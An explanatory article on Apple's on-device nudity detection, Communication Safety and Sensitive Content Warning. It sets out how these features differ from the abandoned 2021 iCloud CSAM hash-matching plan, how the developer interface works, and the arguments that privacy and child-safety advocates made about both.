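# Apple's on-device nudity detection: Communication Safety and Sensitive Content Warning

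## The two image-checking plans of 2021 and how they separated

Communication Safety is a feature on Apple devices that checks for nudity in the photos and videos a child receives or tries to send. If a fourteen-year-old with a Child Account, which an adult manages through Apple's Family Sharing, receives a nude photo in Messages, her phone checks the photo on the device, blurs it and warns her. The warning tells her where to find help and reassures her that she doesn't have to look, but she can still choose to view the photo. If she tries to send a nude photo, the phone warns her before it is sent. Apple doesn't receive the photo or learn that the phone blurred it. Since 2023, adults have had a similar filter called Sensitive Content Warning, which is off by default.

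Apple announced the children's feature in August 2021 alongside a plan to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service. It released the warnings for children that December, but dropped the iCloud plan without ever releasing it. The image fingerprints, the reports to the authorities and the one-in-a-trillion error rate debated in 2021 all concerned the iCloud plan.

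### Three measures on one page

On 5 August 2021 Apple published a web page titled "Child Safety" that set out three changes to its software. New America, a US think tank that opposed the plans, noted in *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) that the changes affected different people and products, although Apple had presented them together. Apple's technology summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), promised all three for later that year, in the United States only.

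One of the three changes was to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and the search function on its devices. Users who asked how to report CSAM would get directions, and those who searched for it would get a message that interest in it is harmful, with an offer of help. New America expected this change to affect privacy the least. The argument was about the other two: warnings about explicit photos in Messages and "CSAM detection" in iCloud Photos. Within weeks Apple had to explain, in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), that these two "do not use the same technology".

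### A classifier on the child's phone

The Messages feature used a nudity classifier, a machine-learning model that detects apparent nudity in images, including images it has not processed before. In 2021 Apple used the term "sexually explicit", but according to New America, the company accepted "nudity filter" as a fair description.

A parent first had to set up Family Sharing, add the child's account and switch the feature on. The classifier then ran on the child's device whenever the child received or was about to send an image in Messages, whether or not the other person used an iPhone. If it flagged the image as explicit, the phone blurred it, and the child had to confirm twice before viewing or sending it. Parents of children under 13 could also choose to get an alert if the child went ahead, an option Apple later dropped.

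Apple (2021) gave its fullest account of both plans in its *Security Threat Model Review*, which describes how each might fail or be abused. According to the review, the Messages classifier does not compare images against a database or generate reports for Apple or the police. It comes as part of the operating system, and Apple never updates it separately. Outside researchers can inspect the code to check these claims.

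Messages between Apple users are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. The classifier did not have to break this encryption because it checked pictures on the child's own phone, after the phone had decrypted them or before it encrypted them. Engineers call this kind of checking client-side scanning. The iCloud plan also ran partly on the phone, which is one reason the two plans were easy to confuse.

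### Fingerprints, vouchers and a threshold

The iCloud plan used hash matching. A hash is a number computed from a file, and nobody can reconstruct the picture from it. With an ordinary hash, changing a single bit of the file changes the whole number, so anyone trading in abuse images could escape detection by cropping them slightly. Apple therefore built NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that gives the same number for an image and for a resized, cropped or black-and-white copy of it. NeuralHash could recognise a copy of a picture already on a list, but it could not identify what a new picture showed, and Apple had not trained it on CSAM.

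The list was to come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, and from similar organisations elsewhere. Apple could not compile it because NCMEC is the only non-governmental body that US law allows to possess the images. To guard against error or political pressure, Apple planned to keep only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. It would then encrypt the hashes, put them in a large table, fill the empty slots with random data and ship the same table to every iPhone as part of the operating system.

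Before uploading a user's photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash, look up the corresponding slot in the table, and make an encryption key from the slot's contents. It would use that key to encrypt a "safety voucher", a small packet holding the photo's hash and a reduced copy of the picture, and send the voucher to Apple along with the photo. Real hashes and random filler in the table would look the same on the phone, so neither its software nor its owner could detect a match. Apple's server would then try to open the voucher with a key of its own. The two keys would agree, and the voucher's outer layer would open, only if the photo was on the list. Cryptographers call this technique private set intersection.

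Each voucher had a second layer beneath the outer one and carried one share of a secret key kept on the phone. Apple could rebuild that key only after collecting enough shares from matching photos. Apple's summary gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares recover the secret and nine reveal nothing. The real threshold was not in the summary, but Apple disclosed it about a week after the announcement, first in an interview with its software chief, Craig Federighi, and then in the threat review, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple expected to start at 30 matching images. Phones would also mix in dummy vouchers full of noise, so that Apple could not count the matches of anyone below that number.

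Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the reduced copies of the matching pictures. If they confirmed CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The owner could appeal.

The two methods would treat a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath differently. According to Apple's questions-and-answers document, the iCloud system was not designed to flag such a photo, since it would not be on any list. A nudity classifier might well react to the same photo if someone sent it to a child's phone, which would then blur it and show a warning.

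The table compares the two plans as Apple described them in August 2021.

| | Warnings in Messages | CSAM detection in iCloud Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Whose photos | Those of children whose parents had switched the feature on | Those of anyone using iCloud Photos, at first in the US |
| What it detects | Explicit images, new or old | Copies of known CSAM |
| Who learns of a detection | The child, and a parent if an under-13 went ahead with alerts on | Apple, once an account passed the threshold, and then NCMEC |
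| What follows | A blurred image, two warnings and the child's own decision | Staff review, then a disabled account and a report |

Apple could have checked iCloud photos on its servers, as Dropbox, Google and Microsoft did with theirs, because it did not at that time encrypt them in a way that locked itself out. Apple said that server-side checking means looking at everybody's photos, whereas its own method would show the company only the matches. New America still called it an open question why Apple had built a system to avoid seeing photos it could already access.

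### One in a trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given iCloud account at less than one in a trillion per year. According to the threat review, Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM, compared the results with NCMEC's hashes and got three false matches. A further test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million images, which is roughly thirty times the measured rate, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one it held. From these assumptions, it set the threshold at 30 matches.

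A rough calculation suggests that an account would be very unlikely to reach the 30-match threshold through independent errors. At one error per million images, an account with a million photos should collect about one false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of collecting 30 or more is around 10⁻³³, and even with five million photos it stays below one in a trillion. But errors may not be independent, since a burst of near-identical shots could all match wrongly together, as could pictures deliberately made to match. Staff review was meant to catch such cases.

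None of this applied to the nudity classifier. The figure describes whole iCloud accounts passing a threshold of 30 hash matches, while the classifier judges one picture at a time, with no list to check against and no review by Apple's staff. The threat review gives no error rate for it. Apple argued instead that its mistakes would do little harm, because a teenager who opened a wrongly blurred photo would find something innocent. That is a fair point about the harm an error does, but it doesn't address how often errors happen. New America wrote that nobody had yet built a filter that reliably catches pornography while letting through medical images, fine art and people in bathing suits.

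### How the plans came apart

Opposition grew through August, and more than 90 civil society organisations, including New America, urged Apple to abandon the changes. Fortune (2021) reported that Apple offered to have an independent auditor oversee the iCloud system, but the opposition continued. On 3 September Apple announced that it would take "additional time over the coming months" to collect views and make improvements. Apple referred to the features together in its statement, and PBS, in *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images* (2021), mentioned both the Messages and iCloud tools. Thorn (2021), a child-safety group, was disappointed that Apple gave no timeline for the pause, and asked for one that included CSAM detection in iCloud.

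Apple released the Messages feature on its own in December 2021, according to the company's correspondence with Gardner (2023), the head of Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for Apple to search iCloud for CSAM. Apple abandoned the iCloud plan in December 2022. It gave a short explanation at the time, in a statement quoted by Cult of Mac: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

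Apple gave its fuller explanation in response to Gardner, who wrote to the company on 30 August 2023. She said it had "quietly killed" a plan she had admired, and warned that her group would go public in a week. She wanted Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, and to give users a proper way to report them. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day that Apple had looked at scanning "from virtually every angle" and concluded that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

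He argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves at a time when breaches were multiplying. A tool that searches for one kind of content would also encourage demands to search for others, in other encrypted services and for other governments. Scanning also makes mistakes, he wrote, and on other platforms innocent people had got into serious trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies.

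These grounds are not equally strong against the 2021 plan. The one about baby pictures is the weakest, since Apple had itself explained that a system matching known images was not designed to flag family photos. On the slippery slope, Apple had changed its mind. When asked in August 2021 whether governments could force it to add other images to the list, the company said no, because it would refuse and the design would prevent it. Two years later, Neuenschwander was asking how users could be sure that nobody had turned such a tool on political activity or religion. The cryptography had not changed in between, but Apple had come to agree with its critics that a promise to refuse was not enough protection.

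Neuenschwander presented Communication Safety, by then on by default for children and extended to video, as the better approach. He wrote that it was meant to disrupt grooming, the process by which an abuser wins a child's trust, by making it harder for predators to pass off the exchange of nude pictures as normal. That may help the child using the phone a good deal, but it does not address Gardner's concern about copies of old abuse images in other people's iCloud accounts. Communication Safety does not check those accounts or report anyone.

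Apple was free to choose as it did because US law requires companies to report the CSAM they know about but not to search for it, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia noted in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). On 13 July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed Amy v. Apple, a proposed class action by victims over the missing detection, under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for their users' content. Goldman expects an appeal, as he writes in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026). According to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office in *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, the state filed its own suit in February 2026 and won its return to state court that July, and Apple has given notice of appeal against that order.

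## What Apple's documentation says the feature does

When a child's phone blurs a nude photo that someone has sent her, what she can do next depends on her age.

### Viewing a photo

According to Apple's support page for parents, the warning in iOS 27, the current iPhone software, lets a child message an adult she trusts, leave the conversation, block the sender or read safety advice online. If she still wants to see the photo, she has to confirm twice. *Detecting sensitive content in media and providing intervention options*, an Apple guide for app makers, shows the two confirmation screens as they looked in iOS 17. On the first, Apple explains what a sensitive photo is and asks, "This photo could be sensitive. Are you sure you want to view?" If she taps "I'm Sure", the next screen reads "It's your choice, but make sure you feel safe", with buttons to view the photo, leave it alone or message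 a grown-up. Apple wants the extra step to give children time to think and to avoid catching them off guard.

A teenager aged 13 to 17 who taps "View" sees the photo. She doesn't need a parent's permission.

Since iOS 18, if a child is under 13, a parent or guardian has had to enter the Screen Time passcode, which controls restrictions on the child's device, before a photo flagged for nudity opens. The warning also prompts the child to start a conversation with a parent. In iOS 27, a parent who has entered the passcode can uncover parts of the photo with a slider, so they don't have to look at all of it to decide whether the child may see it. The age limit varies by country and region.

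How well the rule works depends on how the family uses the passcode. TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) points out that Screen Time is optional, and a parent might choose a code the child can guess or tell her what it is. A parent may now notice if the child uses the code, because Apple (2026) lists among its parental controls an alert to parents when someone enters their passcode on the child's device. Apple doesn't say whether the alert mentions a photo.

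### Sending a photo

A child who tries to send a nude photo gets a similar warning. She can again get help, change her mind or confirm that she wants to go ahead.

Apple has given two accounts of whether a child under 13 also needs the passcode to send a sensitive image. When it introduced the rule for iOS 18, Apple wrote that a parent would have to enter the passcode "in order to view or send a sensitive image". On its current support page, Apple requires the passcode only for viewing. If the child chooses to send an image, Apple describes a prompt to let a parent preview it first, but doesn't say whether the child can dismiss the prompt.

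The current page is probably the better guide because it covers iOS 27 and is more detailed. The older text also omitted the passcode rule's limit to children under 13. If the current page is right, a ten-year-old needs a parent's passcode to open a nude photo but may be able to send one without it. Confirming this would require a test on a child's phone.

Sending nude pictures matters at least as much as viewing them if the aim is to prevent sextortion, which is blackmail with the threat of sharing someone's intimate images. *Learn more about online safety*, the Apple advice that accompanies the warnings, describes scammers who use fake identities to win a victim's trust, get nude pictures and then use them as leverage. A child who receives a picture from such a person can still refuse to send one back, but once she sends one, the scammer can use it to blackmail her.

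### The adult version

Sensitive Content Warning is much less restrictive than Communication Safety. An adult turns it on under Privacy & Security in the phone's settings, and can then switch it off for particular apps. When a nude photo arrives, it appears blurred in its normal place in the conversation, with the words "This may be sensitive" and a "Show" button that reveals it in one tap. Another button leads to safety resources and the option to block the sender.

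For Sensitive Content Warning, the version for adults, Apple tells developers to keep the warning brief and let people send pictures without a check. Its support page is a little less clear about outgoing pictures, because it lists choosing a photo to share in some third-party apps among the places where detection works. In Messages, at least, the feature is meant to spare adults pictures they didn't ask for.

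### Versions and defaults

The first release covered only still images in Messages. Later releases added AirDrop (file transfer between nearby devices), Contact Posters (the pictures callers choose to show on the other person's screen), and FaceTime (Apple's video-calling service). The table's dates before 2025 come from *Explaining Communication Safety* (Rijo, 2026) and TidBITS, and the later entries come from Apple's announcements and support pages.

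| Release | Date | What changed | On by default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 15.2 | December 2021 | Still images in Messages, in the US | Nobody; parents opt in |
| Wider release | 2022 | UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Nobody; parents opt in |
| iOS 17 | September 2023 | Video, AirDrop, Contact Posters, FaceTime video messages, the photo picker, an interface for other companies' apps, and Sensitive Content Warning for adults | Under-13s; accounts differ on teenagers |
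| iOS 18 | September 2024 | Screen Time passcode for under-13s | As before |
| iOS 18.2, test version | October 2024 | Reporting to Apple, first in Australia | As before |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | Live FaceTime calls and shared photo albums | Everyone under 18 |
| iOS 27 | September 2026 | Gore and violence, the slider for parents, and wider reporting | Everyone under 18 |

The disagreement about teenagers goes back to Apple's announcement of iOS 17. MacTech (2023) wrote that the warnings would be on for "the child accounts" in a Family Sharing plan. That phrase doesn't specify ages, and a Child Account can belong to anyone under 18. TidBITS wrote that the default applied to everyone under 17 in Family Sharing. The German technology site Heise reported in *iMessage* that the default applied to under-13s and that parents could set the feature up for teenagers. Rijo cites MacRumors as also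 giving under-13s.

Apple's later announcement fits the narrower account better. Before iOS 26 was released, Apple (2025) said that Communication Safety would "now" be on by default for 13-to-17-year-olds, whether they had a Child Account or a standard one. But this may have been a change only for standard accounts. Under-13s have had the feature on by default since September 2023, and all minors have since September 2025. It is unclear whether teenagers with Child Accounts also had it on by default between those dates.

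The default also depends on the age recorded on the account, so a twelve-year-old whose account gives an adult's date of birth would not have the feature on by default. Parents can turn the feature off, but they can manage it only for a child who has a Child Account in their Family Sharing group. A sixteen-year-old with a standard account may be able to turn it off herself, since Apple's *Check for sensitive images and videos in Screen Time on iPhone* places the switch in the phone's own Screen Time settings. Apple doesn't address this case directly.

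Gore and violence are the first kind of content besides nudity that the feature detects. Apple describes this material as graphic or disturbing depictions, including fictional ones, of violence, injury, death or cruelty toward people. Either a clip from a horror film or footage of a real killing could therefore set off a warning. The check covers recorded FaceTime messages but not live calls, and it doesn't run on the Apple Vision Pro headset.

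The content checked for nudity also depends on the device. A Mac checks Messages, Contact Posters and shared albums, but Apple does not list AirDrop or FaceTime among the features checked there. An Apple Watch checks FaceTime video messages but not live calls. A child who switches from an iPhone to a Mac can therefore lose some protection even with the setting on.

### Other companies' apps

Apple's nudity detection checks photos received in apps such as WhatsApp or Snapchat only if the app's developer has built it in. Developers can do this with SensitiveContentAnalysis, a programming interface available since iOS 17 and macOS 14.

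The app's maker first adds an entitlement, a permission written into the app's code signature. Any paid member of Apple's App Store developer programme can add it after accepting the licence terms, but people with free accounts and companies building apps for internal use cannot. Without the entitlement, the interface never returns a positive result. The app then asks the phone which of three analysis policies applies:

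- `disabled` means that the app can't use the detection. Neither Communication Safety nor Sensitive Content Warning is on, the user has switched off warnings for that app, or the app lacks the entitlement.
- `simpleInterventions` means that Sensitive Content Warning is on. Apple advises a small warning in place of the picture, for incoming material only.
- `descriptiveInterventions` means that Communication Safety is on. Apple advises a warning that takes over the view, in words a child can understand, with two screens to get past. The app should check pictures before sending as well as on arrival.

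If the policy allows it, the app can use the interface to check whether a picture or video is sensitive. Since Apple added detection of gore and violence, the app can also distinguish these from nudity. For live video, the interface analyses frames from the stream, so a video-conferencing app can check every participant during a call. Apple supplies a QR code that triggers the warning, so programmers can test their screens without handling explicit pictures.

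Apple lets developers design the warning in their own apps. They could copy the screens in Messages or refuse to show the picture at all. For gore, Apple recommends a control that removes the blur gradually, because a violent image can be traumatic the moment it appears. For nudity, it considers a simple confirmation enough. Two apps can therefore handle the same picture quite differently under the same Communication Safety setting, even though both use the same classifier.

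Apple's developer licence forbids an app from sending any information off the device about whether the classifier flagged something. A messaging company, for example, isn't allowed to use the interface to compile a list of customers who send nude pictures. Apple says the interface exists to protect people from unwanted content and should not become a way to report on their behaviour. Its guide doesn't describe any technical barrier that would stop an app from breaking this rule.

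The need for adoption has one partial exception. According to Apple's support page, the phone also checks a photo or video when a child selects it to share "in some third-party apps", which the page does not name. In 2023 Apple described this as a check in the photo picker, the system window for choosing pictures. A check there can catch a picture that the child shares from the photo library, but would not catch one taken with an app's own camera or one sent to the child. Apple's list of covered services also does not include websites, or photos that a child takes but does not share.

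### What leaves the device

According to Apple, detection alone doesn't send anything to Apple or notify parents. The passcode alert is separate and notifies a parent that someone used the code.

A user can choose to send the content to Apple. If the phone detects nudity in an iMessage (a message sent through Apple's own service) or a FaceTime video call, the warning includes an option to report the sender. Warnings about gore and violence don't include this option. Australia got it first, in October 2024. *Statement on Apple user reporting safety measure*, by the country's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, explained that children had the option by default, while adults had to opt in. In June 2026 it was available in certain countries, and Apple promised to expand it worldwide. Apple now advises families to update all their devices to iOS 27 and its equivalents to make sure they have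 it.

According to Apple's privacy notice for the option, the report contains the reported images, videos or frames, the contact details of the people in the conversation, and any comments the user adds. A report from iMessage can also include a limited number of messages from before and after the picture, with their times and senders. The phone encrypts the report before sending it. A trained team at Apple reviews it and may pass it to the police, and Apple may take action against the sender's account. Apple keeps the report for two years and does not share details of it with the others in the conversation.

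Apple's notice describes the option as a way to report "harmful and illegal nudity", but the classifier only detects whether nudity appears to be present. It can't distinguish an abuser's picture from one that a boyfriend sent with the recipient's consent. The person who presses the button has to make that judgement, and then Apple's reviewers do. The feature still generates no reports on its own, as Apple promised in 2021, but a user can now start one from its warning. The report gives Apple messages that end-to-end encryption had kept from it.

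A smaller exception is an opt-in programme that sends Apple statistics on how families use the feature. According to Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025), these include the percentage of images and videos flagged as explicit and the number of taps on "Ways to get help". Apple combines the figures from many devices and uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. Apple's *Improve Sensitive Content Warning & Privacy* (2025) describes a similar programme for adults. Both programmes give Apple some information about detections, but Apple can't link it to a participant's account.

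### What Apple leaves out

Apple explains what happens after a detection far more fully than how the detection works. Its Platform Security guide lists chapters on facial recognition, car keys and finding lost devices, but none on Communication Safety. The closest chapter, *Screen Time security*, covers how parents' settings are sent between devices and which usage statistics Apple collects, but it doesn't mention the nudity classifier. Apple does not seem to have published a research paper on the model either.

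Outsiders can't look up which pictures Apple used to train the classifier, or how well those pictures represent different ages, body types and skin colours. Apple also doesn't say how much of a video the phone examines. It isn't entirely clear what the classifier is meant to detect, because the warnings refer to nudity but the developer interface names the category `sexuallyExplicit`. Apple doesn't explain whether the model treats a non-sexual nude differently from a sexual one.

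Apple's documentation also doesn't give the threshold. A classifier of this kind normally gives each picture a score, and its makers choose the score at which the phone should react. A lower threshold catches more nude pictures but also blurs more innocent ones. Apps that use the interface learn only whether a picture was flagged, not its score, so they can't choose a stricter or looser setting.

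Without published error rates, parents can't know how much to trust a warning. Even a low error rate can make most warnings wrong when nude pictures are rare. In a hypothetical case, a child receives 1,000 pictures, two of them nude, and the classifier catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The child gets about 12 warnings, and 10 of them are false.

Apple could not work out the classifier's accuracy from the opt-in statistics. In that example, it would learn that the phone had flagged 1.2% of the pictures, but it would get the same figure from a perfect classifier if the child had received 12 nude pictures. Apple never sees the pictures, so it can't tell the two cases apart. To measure accuracy, it would need to test the classifier on images that people had already labelled, and it has not published such a test.

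Outsiders could run their own test, although TidBITS expected it to take significant effort because the algorithm is proprietary and hidden. They would also have to repeat it, because a new version of iOS can bring a new model, so results from iOS 17 may not hold for iOS 27.

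## What privacy and child-safety advocates argued

Many of the objections to Communication Safety concerned the optional alerts for parents of children under 13, which Apple dropped before release.

Before the child opened or sent a flagged photo, the phone would have told her that her parents would be alerted if she went ahead. They would not have been alerted if she decided against it, and the alert would not have contained the photo. But McKinney and Portnoy (2021), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, said in *Apple's Plan to "Think Different" about Encryption Opens a Backdoor* that the phone would have saved a copy that the parents could view later and the child could not delete. They added that the alerts would also affect people who had never agreed to them. A child who sent a friend a photo, for example, would not know that the friend's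 parents might see it.

### Why critics opposed the alerts

On 19 August 2021, more than 90 organisations asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to abandon both the Messages feature and the iCloud plan. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, coordinated their letter. Arab News, in *Policy groups ask Apple to drop plans to inspect iMessages*, called the effort the largest campaign yet over an encryption issue at a single company. The signatories included groups in Nigeria, Nepal and Brazil, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which hosts the *Coalition Letter to Apple* (2021).

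The signatories objected that Apple had assumed the "parent" and "child" accounts belonged to a real parent and child who got on well. In some families, the adult who organises the account is an abuser. They thought LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were particularly at risk, since an alert could reveal a child's sexuality to their parents before the child was ready to tell them.

The EFF argued that Apple had misjudged where the danger comes from. Sexual assault happens most often in the home and family, it wrote, and parents are more likely than strangers to produce CSAM. It gave the example of a ten-year-old who photographs bruises that a parent has left in places normally hidden by clothes. If the child sent the photo to someone for help and the classifier flagged it as nudity, the phone would alert that parent.

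The alerts could also have affected adults. New America pointed out that Apple couldn't verify who in a Family Sharing group was a child, so an abusive husband could enter a false date of birth for his wife and learn something about the pictures she sent. Leaving the group might not be safe. The privacy researcher Christopher Parsons (2021) explained in *Apple's Monitoring of Children's Communications Content Puts Children and Adults at Risk* that cutting off an abuser's surveillance can provoke violence.

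Parsons accepted that alerts might help some parents stop an abuser from grooming their child, but he thought Apple had given parents little guidance on what to do after an alert. For example, a parent might be afraid to report that a child had sent a nude picture of herself, in case the authorities took the child away. He also expected some children to get around the feature by uploading pictures to less secure storage services and sending links, which would leave those pictures more exposed to a data breach.

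Nobody had used the feature yet, so the critics based these arguments on what they knew about abuse and families. The option to back out was a safeguard against unwanted disclosure, but it would have done little for a child who needed to send a photo of their bruises.

The letter's signatories also feared that the classifier would wrongly flag art, health information and educational material, which children have a right to receive under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. McKinney and Portnoy raised the same concern, noting that a filter on Tumblr, a blogging site, had flagged pictures of Pomeranian puppies in 2018. Mistakes by other companies' software show what can go wrong with a nudity filter, but they are little evidence of how often Apple's is wrong.

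### Why critics opposed the scanner itself

The letter's signatories also said governments could compel Apple to extend the alerts to other accounts and the detection to other kinds of images. McKinney and Portnoy thought Apple would only have to retrain the classifier or change a setting to do this, and they called the feature "a fully built system just waiting for external pressure". They wrote that a government that outlaws homosexuality might demand that the feature restrict LGBTQ+ content, or an authoritarian government might demand that it detect protest flyers.

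Fourteen computer scientists and security researchers made the most detailed technical case that October. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined client-side scanning in general and concluded that it creates serious risks for everyone, while its benefit to the police is doubtful. One precedent it cited was Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs from 2009. Advertised as a pornography filter, Green Dam also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Bugs in the program also let any website a user visited take over the computer.

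Abelson and colleagues' argument fits the iCloud plan much better than a warning. They counted systems that only ask users to reconsider as client-side scanning, and wrote that their analysis applied whoever the system notified. But they also distinguished scanning, which works against the user, from antivirus software and ad blockers, which protect her. Without the alerts, Communication Safety is closer to an ad blocker. Several of the attacks they described, such as framing someone with a picture made to trigger a report, would not work if the phone reports nothing. Two of their concerns still apply. Someone could redirect the classifier to other content, and any extra software on a phone may contain bugs.

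### Why child-safety groups supported Apple

WeProtect Global Alliance, which brings together more than 200 governments, companies and organisations working against online child abuse, had recommended on-device safety measures. Its head of policy, Chloe Setter, welcomed Apple's plans in *Apple's fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer*. She argued that the Messages feature would preserve end-to-end encryption because Apple would not get access to the messages. She also pointed out that privacy matters to survivors of abuse, who may have to live with other people sharing pictures of it. She wrote that the impact of the tools was yet to be seen and that more work was needed to detect grooming and new abuse images.

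The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which collects reports of abuse images in Britain, urged Apple not to abandon its plans. It quoted a WeProtect letter whose signatories included NCMEC, the British children's charity NSPCC and 5Rights, a children's digital rights group. The signatories asked Apple to release "the detection technology" as soon as possible and argued that the privacy of all users, including people who share CSAM, should not come before the rights of an abused child. That argument mainly supports the iCloud plan, so the letter is weaker evidence that they supported the Messages feature.

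In July 2022, two British officials, Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, offered a more specific defence. They wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) that they were not setting out government policy. They thought the debate had focused too much on offenders exchanging known abuse images, and they divided online abuse into seven patterns, each of which might need different measures.

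In one of these patterns, an offender grooms a child and persuades her to send a nude picture, often as a first step to blackmail. Levy and Robinson suggested that software on the child's phone could detect nudity, warn her before she sends the picture and encourage her to report the conversation if she is worried. They also considered making it very hard for a child's account to send nude pictures.

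They argued that the usual technical weaknesses of client-side scanning matter less here. The victim has little reason to tamper with the software on her phone, even if the offender tampers with his. He also gains nothing by sending a harmless picture that sets off a false warning. A nude picture altered to escape detection could help him if it still looked convincing to the child, but they thought this unlikely.

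This is a good argument for a feature like Communication Safety, though it doesn't answer the fear that a government could redirect the classifier. For hash matching, Levy and Robinson proposed outside audits and cryptographic proof that the list contained only CSAM, but a nudity classifier has no such list to audit. They also said that warnings must be reasonably reliable or people will tire of them. They called for more research on how a false warning affects the two people in the conversation.

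The two officials largely agreed with Apple's critics about the risks of involving parents. They warned that giving parents access to a child's messages could be harmful in abusive or controlling homes, and that even a system that kept the content from parents might put some children at additional risk.

### What Apple changed in November 2021

Apple dropped the parental alerts in November 2021, a month before it released the feature. Critics had told the company that notifying parents could endanger a child in a violent or abusive home. Children of all ages would instead get advice on getting help from a trusted adult. Gruber (2021), who writes the Apple site Daring Fireball, thought this "a good middle ground".

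The EFF called the change good news in *Victory*, a newsletter from that month. It also noted that Apple's sample warnings now used "naked" instead of "sexually explicit". LGBTQ+ advocates had asked for this because censors often use "sexually explicit" to block LGBTQ+ material. In its review of the year, the EFF called the removal of the alerts a partial victory. It still held that client-side scanning was incompatible with promises of privacy, but its remaining demand to Apple was about the iCloud plan.

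The group's petition page, *Tell Apple*, now says "We won!" and that the scanning plans Apple dropped in late 2022 covered both iCloud and iMessage. The page is wrong about iMessage, where the classifier had by then been checking children's pictures for about a year.

### Does a private warning break encryption?

McKinney and Portnoy defined a secure messenger as one in which only the user and the intended recipients can read messages "or otherwise analyze their contents". They dismissed as a play on words the defence that Apple's check happened before encryption or after decryption. Taken literally, their definition may rule out any classifier Apple supplies, even if Apple never learns the result.

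Their practical objection, though, was that the system could reveal something about a message to an outsider. In another post from the campaign, the EFF wrote that the scanner "informs a third party, which breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption". Once Apple removed the alerts, the system no longer informed a third party. Levy and Robinson noted that some people would object even to a system that revealed only that it had flagged something. Communication Safety doesn't report flags to Apple, except through the opt-in statistics.

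The released feature therefore doesn't break end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. The risk is that a later update could add reporting. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) still recommends rejecting client-side scanning.

Reporting a picture to Apple reveals messages, but only when someone in the conversation chooses to do it. In 2021 the EFF had proposed better reporting tools as an alternative to scanning, citing the Center for Democracy and Technology's finding that user reports help to detect abuse in encrypted services. Parsons also preferred to let children decide what to report. Apple later added a reporting option, but attached it to the classifier's warning instead of replacing the classifier. Levy and Robinson doubted that reporting could be enough, because many abused children don't report what happened or don't recognise it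 as abuse until much later.

### Does the passcode rule bring back parental disclosure?

Since 2024, a child under 13 has needed the Screen Time passcode to open a photo flagged for nudity. Unless she knows the code, she has to ask a parent, who may then see the photo. This restores some of the parental involvement that Apple removed in 2021.

In the first design, a child could have opened the photo herself, and her parents would have received an alert. Now she needs their passcode to open it. In both versions, her parents learn nothing if she leaves the photo blurred. The passcode rule therefore restricts access more, but it doesn't tell parents about a photo without the child's knowledge, except possibly when she has guessed the code, since Apple can notify parents when someone uses it.

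The 2021 alert also covered photos that the child sent, but the passcode may now be needed only for viewing. If so, the child in the EFF's example could probably send the photo of her bruises without her parent's permission. But an adult whose partner has registered her as a child under 13 would need his passcode to open an incoming photo that the phone flagged, so the critics' concern about controlling partners still applies to her.

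### Does gore detection confirm the critics' prediction?

The critics were right that Apple could easily extend the detection. Parsons expected it to spread from photos to video, which happened in 2023. Apple also offered it to adults that year, and extended it to gore and violence in 2026. McKinney and Portnoy had named new types of content and accounts other than children's as ways Apple could extend it.

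So far, the critics have been wrong about how the expansion would work. They expected governments to force it on Apple and use it for censorship or surveillance. Apple instead presented the additions as safety features, left the adult version off by default and did not add automatic reports. A teenager who gets a warning about a violent video can still watch it. The British plan to require blocking by law is closer to what the critics feared.

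New America had argued that a warning alone can discourage people from sending or looking at something. Gore detection makes this argument more relevant, since footage of police violence or war may be both graphic and politically important. Research on how teenagers respond would be needed to determine whether the warnings discourage them from watching such footage.

### The complaint that Apple does too little

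Heat Initiative protested at Apple's developer conference on 8 June 2026. Its chief executive, Sarah Gardner, who had pressed Apple over iCloud in 2023, spoke to attendees while chained to a tree at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. Cull (2026) reports in *WWDC 2026* that she called on Apple's incoming chief executive, John Ternus, to remove deepfake apps from the App Store and CSAM from iCloud. The women's group UltraViolet joined the protest. In their joint press release, *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling the Spread*, the groups accused Apple of enabling people to create and distribute CSAM.

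The apps that WWDC protesters opposed included some that use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. According to pamphlets at the protest, the App Store had at least 47 such apps, AppleInsider reported in *Protesters target WWDC in call for nudify app store bans*. Communication Safety might blur one of these fakes when it reaches a child's phone, but it can't stop a classmate from making it or sending it to others.

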